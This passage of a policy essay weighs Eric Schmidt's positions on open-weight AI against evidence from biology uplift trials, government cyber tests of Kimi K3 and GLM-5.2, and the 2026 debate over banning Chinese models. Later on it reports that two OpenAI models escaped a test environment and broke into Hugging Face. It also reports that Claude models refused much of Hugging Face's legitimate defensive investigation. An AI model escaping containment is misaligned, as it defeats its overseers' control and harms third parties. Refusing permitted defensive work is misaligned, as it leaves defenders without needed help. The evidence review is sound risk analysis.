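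After DeepSeek released R1, Schmidt began to worry about the spread of Chinese models, without giving up his earlier worry about terrorists. He repeated the terrorist warning in TIME in November 2025, a month before he asked America in the same magazine to lead in open source. In a talk in the spring of 2026, he argued both that a malicious person might adapt an open model and that cheap Chinese models might spread Chinese values around the world. He had never called for a ban on open models, so he didn't have to retract one when he called for American ones.

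Schmidt may want small models open and the most powerful ones closed, though his appeals for open models rarely include this limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* would forbid open release only above a certain level of danger. When the investor Chamath Palihapitiya pointed out on All-In that even Meta was struggling to stay open, Schmidt replied that developers were releasing smaller models, which could spread AI in a controlled and Western-aligned way. But he made his first appeal in response to R1, which was close to the best models of its day, and small models alone would not reclaim the lead from Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4. He also expects small models to become very powerful through distillation, and their spread would be hard to control because anyone could download and alter them.

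Schmidt's words fit best with the view that open models will spread no matter what the West does, so the West should supply at least some of them. He prefers proliferation based on Western values to proliferation based on Chinese ones. This view also explains how he can dislike China's open releases and ask for American ones in the same year. He has not given up on control entirely. In the spring of 2026, he was still calling for an agreement among many parties to act before an attack, but he also compared such agreements to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, whose members gain by breaking their agreements.

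This argument supports matching the best Chinese release, but Schmidt asks for leadership in open source, which would seem to mean beating it. If a Chinese model is already free, an equally capable Western model gives a terrorist little that is new, while a clearly better one gives him something he could not get before. Schmidt has not addressed this difference. He has also said little about an objection that Slashdot readers raised within hours of the Financial Times story, that China can download American open models too. His own account of Chinese laboratories building on Western models in 2024 suggests that they would.

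Western values do almost nothing against misuse. When Schmidt explains these values, he talks about women's rights, minority rights and freedom of expression. In an older interview, GZERO Media's *Beating China at AI*, he objected to Chinese-inspired algorithms shaping what teenagers see. These concerns are about ordinary users and what a model tells them. In the spring 2026 talk, he himself distinguished values from safety, and his example of a safety measure was a model that gives a suicidal user a helpline instead of a method. A model's values make no difference to someone who wants to grow a virus, and that person can strip the refusals from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one. A Western developer might test more carefully before release or answer to stricter laws, but any resulting drop in misuse would come from the testing and the laws, which a Chinese developer could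 match.

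## Whether free release adds to the danger: objections and evidence

Most of Schmidt's critics accept that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, and that users can remove its safeguards. But they doubt that this adds much danger, because a terrorist who downloads a new model could already have used a search engine, a textbook or a model that someone else released last year. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that a release adds beyond these existing sources.

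### Help for novices and for determined groups in biology

Sceptics argue that what mainly stops beginners from making a biological weapon is a lack of laboratory skills, which are hard to learn from text. Scientific journals already describe how to work with dangerous viruses. If the sceptics are right, one more free model makes little difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this idea, run in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.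 Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Experts had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their forecasts averaged 27% with models and 12% without.

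The models did help a little. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without models. Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the model made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

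Novices gained much more from models when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The main models in the study were closed, and almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The two trials are compatible, since a novice can get the right answer from a model and still lack the skill to use it.

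Planning an attack falls between the two. In the Amazon study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had non-experts write attack plans with either a model or an ordinary search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed a material improvement for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

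Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, but with current open models. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A trial of twenty people cannot establish that, especially without a control group that had no model.

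Schmidt could reply that average results don't answer his argument, which needs only one capable attacker among millions of users. The Kimi user who scored 56 may have been lucky or unusually able, but that is the kind of person he worries about. Unlike these volunteers, a determined group could also recruit a trained biologist, choose its most able members and keep trying for years. But it would have to find its own laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect, and that measuring how much a model helps experts will take new kinds of study. The trials are fairly good evidence that a lone beginner with a 2025 model would probably fail, but weak evidence about anyone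 else.

OpenAI came closer to testing what a determined group could do by attacking its own model. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger. Few terrorist groups could match OpenAI's training methods, so this is useful evidence of how much a skilled group could have got out of gpt-oss. It does not show what people could then do in a laboratory, and the model is now more than a year old.

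OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of OpenAI's. Reflection judged Beam by a similar standard and rated its risk "Limited", meaning it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models.

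Each company may be right about its own model, but this standard loosens over time because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of small steps could therefore lead to a very dangerous open model without any developer failing the test. Schmidt and his co-authors drew their red line at a virologist's skills, a threshold that stays fixed as new models are released.

Judging by test results, open models may already have reached that line. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Open models have improved a great deal since. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that the open model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall in June 2026 as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. The laboratory trial suggests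 that such knowledge does not turn a novice into a virologist, but it tested models from mid-2025. Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* that by September 2026 one safety expert was warning of a "Mythos" moment in biology, a reference to the Anthropic model that proved very good at finding software flaws.

### Cyberattacks and the defenders' case

A cyberattack takes no laboratory skill, but supporters of open models say defenders need these models too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies and investors, argues that defenders must have models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that openness lets many teams find and fix flaws.

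In official tests, the best Chinese open models did much worse than the best closed ones. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 step 17, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that let an intruder run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 couldn't do this with any of them.

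Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company would usually be harder to attack. The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 kept long attacks going where GLM-5.2 had often stalled early, but had no verified successes on a harder set of problems.

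These comparisons probably overstate the protection the gap provides. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer has to get past them and may lose their account for trying. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Many attackers may therefore find a weaker model like Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger one that often refuses.

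The defenders' best example comes from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help it investigate. According to its account, quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), they "refused a large part of that work" because their guardrails treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened. *中国AI模型促使美国业界更重视开源生态* (Wu, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that when Nvidia launched an alliance for open security tools on 27 July, it cited the case as evidence that defenders need open frontier models.

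The case counts against Schmidt in two ways. Safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders during an emergency, and the intruders in this case were closed models that their developer had failed to contain. But the case is a poor argument for releasing ever stronger open models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the best closed models.

Companies could also give trusted defenders closed models that refuse less. Some already offer special access for defensive research, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Such access would have to be in place before an attack, and Foerster says academics who study offensive methods find it much harder to get. Schmidt could fairly add that a model that does not refuse helps an attacker just as much as it helped Hugging Face.

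### How much time closed models buy

If open models always catch up, keeping a dangerous model closed only delays the problem. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related objection to Hall, that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. Schmidt's best answer is that a delay is useful if governments and companies use it to prepare.

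Open models now match closed ones after only a short delay. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the closed frontier in cyber ability by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. UK AISI had earlier put the gap at six to ten months. For general ability, CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and its later comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies a gap of about six. Schmidt's figure of six months is therefore reasonable.

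Suppose a company releases a closed model today, 5 December 2026, that can reliably break into well-defended networks. If the gap of four to seven months holds, a model with the same ability would become available for anyone to download between early April and early July 2027, or in early August if the gap is eight months.

Several things could change those dates. A Chinese developer would have to publish the model, and Beijing's proposed export controls might prevent that. Some abilities also spread more slowly than others. Kimi K3 could occasionally complete the network attack but could not produce one full browser exploit. This example counts time from public release, so if the company had tested the model privately for months beforehand, anyone it warned would have had longer to prepare.

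The same few months help defenders more in computing than in biology. Software companies can use a closed model to find and patch flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open model, although many users install patches late. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that defending against a new pandemic virus would take years even in the best case. If he is right, four to seven months might be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders but would not be enough to develop and distribute vaccines.

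### The 2026 debate over a ban

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and within days reports appeared that some Trump administration officials were weighing restrictions on Chinese models, including barring American companies from using them. Such a bar is very different from forbidding developers to publish dangerous weights, because a terrorist would ignore a rule for American businesses.

Nvidia's letter followed on 24 July, and 77 organisations had signed it within three days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of released weights, but they oppose a ban and ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. Schmidt also wants strong American open models, but he would probably reject the signatories' suggestion that openness may be one of the most important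 paths to safety. The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it without defending Chinese models.

Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Mistral and Reflection, both of which Schmidt has invested in, make open models. Google and OpenAI signed even though they depend on closed models, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

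In August, nearly 200 start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to the government to defend access to Chinese models in particular. They said losing it would amount to a "tax on intelligence", according to People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026). The start-ups want cheap models, and the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper had its own reasons to publicise their letter. The start-ups' dependence on Chinese models supports Schmidt's prediction that people will choose them because they are free, which he sees as a danger.

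Brookings, a Washington think tank, also opposes a ban. It compares the idea to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for raising prices at home and helping Chinese carmakers dominate elsewhere. It recommends building better American open models instead, which is close to Schmidt's advice. But its claim that the alleged threats to national security have "little to no supporting evidence" is hard to reconcile with the official tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

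Amodei takes the security threat seriously but rejects a ban, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He still thinks open models may carry a higher risk of cyber and biological attacks, but points out that the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to them because biological weapons threaten it too.

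Amodei's position is the closest to Schmidt's. Both men support chip limits, want to judge models by what they can do, and think some cooperation with China is possible. They differ over influence. Schmidt worries about the widespread use of Chinese models in itself, while Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and considers it irrelevant to that fear whether American businesses use Chinese models.

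Amodei's proposals also partly serve his company's interests. Closed-model developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models, and the Trump adviser David Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A ban on Chinese competitors would probably have helped Anthropic too, so Amodei's opposition to a ban is more credible than his support for tests and limits on distillation. Schmidt has a similar interest because he is an investor in Anthropic.

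It is unclear whether Schmidt would ban American companies from using Chinese models. His red line concerns what developers publish, not whose models businesses use, and his appeals for Western open models suggest that he would rather compete. A ban might help Reflection by removing its strongest free competitors from the American market. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that, by the companies' own scores, neither Reflection's Beam nor the open model that Meta released a day earlier matched the top Chinese models on a widely used test of computer tasks. A ban would therefore have left American businesses to choose between a weaker free model and paying for a closed one.
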